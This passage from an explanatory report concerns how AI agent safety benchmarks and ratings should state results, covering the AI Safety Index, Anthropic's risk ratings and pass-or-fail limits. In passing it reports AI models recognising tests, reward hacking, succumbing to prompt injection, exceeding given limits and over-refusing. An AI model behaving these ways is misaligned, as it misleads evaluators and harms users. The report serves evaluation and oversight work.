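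| A joint measure of safety and usefulness | Yes, in the count of tasks where the agent did what it should |
| Unnecessary refusals of harmless requests | No, because all 200 tasks contained a danger |
| Harm weighted by severity | Partly, because it counts serious violations without weights |
| Variation between runs, with 95% intervals | No, because each agent had one run per task |
| How people checked the judge, if it was a language model | No |
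| Correlation with tests of general capability | No, because this needs many models |

The organisation could describe the tools, permissions and judge in an appendix, but it would need further tests for most of the rest.

None of the eight items is a fixed limit or a verdict, so a benchmark could satisfy the whole list without helping a buyer decide whether any agent is acceptable. People who build a benchmark don't know who will use an agent or for what, so the buyer has to set the limit.

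Many benchmarks leave out much of what is on the list. Li and colleagues catalogued 45, including a few related tools and datasets, and found that 26 didn't give the number of tasks or the number of tools. Of the 40 that test agents' behaviour, 24 report only safety, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them and one measures over-refusal.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) deals mainly with whether an agent's score can be trusted. It covers whether only an agent with the relevant ability can solve a task, whether the scoring correctly identifies solutions, and whether the benchmark's makers disclose its weaknesses and statistical uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, could count an empty response as a success. A safety tester can look for similar faults by scoring an agent that does nothing, which should get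 no credit for finished work.

Official guidance doesn't yet settle how to report a test that no agent passes, because NIST's guide was still a draft in early 2026 and the government institutes' best-practice document doesn't cover interpretation.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known public report in which no company does well. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. The Index grades companies' safety practices, including governance and openness, so its scores are not violation rates. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June.

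| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

The "existential safety" column concerns preparation for threats to humanity's survival. The Future of Life Institute says the experts graded each area against "absolute performance standards with discretionary weights". Unlike an AILuminate grade, a company's grade therefore doesn't depend on its competitors, and all nine companies could fail. But it is unclear which grade would mean that a company's practices are adequate. Only an F counts as failing, yet the panel judged even the best companies'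 work on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

The Index's summary has no confidence intervals, and the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how reliable the ranking is. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points. If the seven experts' differences between the two companies had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the lead would be 0.10 to 0.66. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be −0.08 to 0.84, which includes zero. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean much in either case. Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, though its new score is only 0.02 below the boundary.

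The first finding in the institute's own summary is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top" of the ranking. Four of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower grade than before, and only Meta got a higher one.

Several news outlets gave more prominence to the poor results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put the best grade in the headline and warned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with weakened commitments and reported that Anthropic came first "but received only a C+". The summary of Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) gives Anthropic's top score and the industry's failure in one sentence.

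In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, the journalist Krishan (2026) did describe the top-ranked company as the safest, calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts" in his opening, but to contrast its rank with its reported military role. These four articles are not a representative sample, but they suggest that journalists will report a poor absolute result when it is given as a simple grade.

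### The risk ratings for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic combines an overall risk rating with comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated the model's overall alignment risk "very low". Two months later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", one step worse.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
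|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Very low | Low |
| Automated behavioural audit | Best of Anthropic's models to date | Best of any model to date |
| Prompt injection | Better than Opus 4.8, with some of the largest gains in agent safety | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported test |
| Misuse | Cooperated least of the models in the audit | Refused malicious requests least often in tests of coding and computer use |

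The audit runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model is also much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it is given. The main comparative alignment results therefore improved while the overall rating got worse. The misuse results are less favourable to Opus 5.5, but they come from different tests, and Anthropic ran the later test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

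Anthropic had changed the rating from "very low" to "low" before it released Opus 5.5. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, and these reports cover all the company's models at the time of publication. The change is therefore not a finding that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5.

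The rating can also get worse while audit scores improve, because the rating covers more than the audit. The Risk Report assesses known misalignment separately from severe misalignment that testing might have missed. One of its stated limitations is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A good audit score is mostly evidence about known misbehaviour, whereas the incidents gave the company reason to worry about what its tests miss. Another explanation for rising risk, from the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, is that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities.

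Neither card's summary gives a probability for "low" or "very low", so an outsider can't tell how much the risk changed or what result would have led to a worse rating. Anthropic itself confused the two terms in an earlier system card, whose summary said "low" where the detailed section said "very low" until the company corrected it on 25 June. A reader could spot the error by comparing the two passages, but had no number to check either against. The blogger thezvi complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of the newer Mythos 5.2 is low.

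The Opus 5 rating also depended on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated "very low". Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This is reasonable if both points are true, but any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is a good example of how to combine the two kinds of claim. It describes the alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Because both claims are in one sentence, anyone who quotes the whole sentence includes the warning with the reassurance.

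### Objections to pass-or-fail verdicts

A verdict can hide progress. If the organisation's previous agent had a violation rate of 60% and B has 34%, both fail, although B is much better. The report gives the rates and the gap after the verdict, but people who see only the headline won't read that far. eWeek's headline would have been the same even if Meta hadn't improved. Where progress is important, the report can include it in the verdict: "B fails, but breaks rules about half as often as last year's agent."

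Any single limit is also partly arbitrary, so the organisation can show the verdicts at several limits and give a reason for each limit. For example, it could use the limits that follow from its lowest and highest estimates of what a violation costs.

| Limit | Average cost of a violation | A (80 violations) | B (68 violations) | An agent with 4 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | Exceeds | Exceeds | Meets |
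| 1% | $500 | Exceeds | Exceeds | Not shown either way |
| 0.2% | $2,500 | Exceeds | Exceeds | Exceeds |

The choice of limit matters a lot for the last agent but not for B, because the test shows that B exceeds any limit below about 28%. The organisation should still say which limit it chose beforehand, or a developer could quote only the most lenient row.

A test may fail to separate agents if its tasks are too hard for all of them. A strict limit doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves the violation rates unchanged. If two agents break a rule in almost every task, the comparison depends entirely on the few tasks in which only one of them does. A significant result at the 5% level requires at least six such tasks, even if the same agent does worse in all of them. A tester can add easier tasks and report each level of difficulty separately, but should decide to do this before seeing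 which agent benefits.

Some evidence supports the worry that people will read a leader's name as an endorsement. METR and another outside evaluator tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Key4biz's headline, *Anthropic rilascia il primo modello approvato da soggetti esterni*, called it the first model "approved" by outsiders, though the article explained that the testing was not a certification.

Leaving out the names would prevent this, but it would hide useful information from buyers and take pressure off the worst developers. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the security company Gray Swan, hopes his company's public Frontier Hazard Tracker will start a "race to the top". Different models lead on different tests in the tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes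 to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time.

Naming the leader on each test makes it harder to present one model as the safest overall. But readers could still take a score of 0.8% from 25 scenarios as a pass under a 1% limit, though even zero violations in 25 independent scenarios would rule out only rates above about 11%. A report can reduce the risk of false endorsement by stating the rank and the verdict in the same sentence, as in "B broke rules less often than A, and both fail the limit", and by printing the verdict beside each agent's name in every table.

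### When there is no standard

Researchers often test agents without a particular user in mind, so they have no tolerable loss from which to derive a limit. They should state this where the limit would otherwise go and avoid words such as "safe", "acceptable" and "low-risk", which suggest that one exists. For A and B, they could write:

> No agreed limit on violations exists for this kind of work, so the test cannot show whether either agent is safe enough. In 1,000 tasks like these, a user should expect about 400 violations from A and 340 from B.

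The expected numbers let readers apply their own limits. The researchers can also report the lowest limit that each agent could be shown to meet. For B this is about 40%, because its true rate could plausibly be nearly that high. A buyer with no exact limit in mind can still see that 40% is too much.

A human reference can also help. If careful employees broke a rule in 3% of the same tasks, the report could say that B did so about 11 times as often. That figure would still be a comparison, and the employees' rate would become a standard only if the buyer was willing to accept it.
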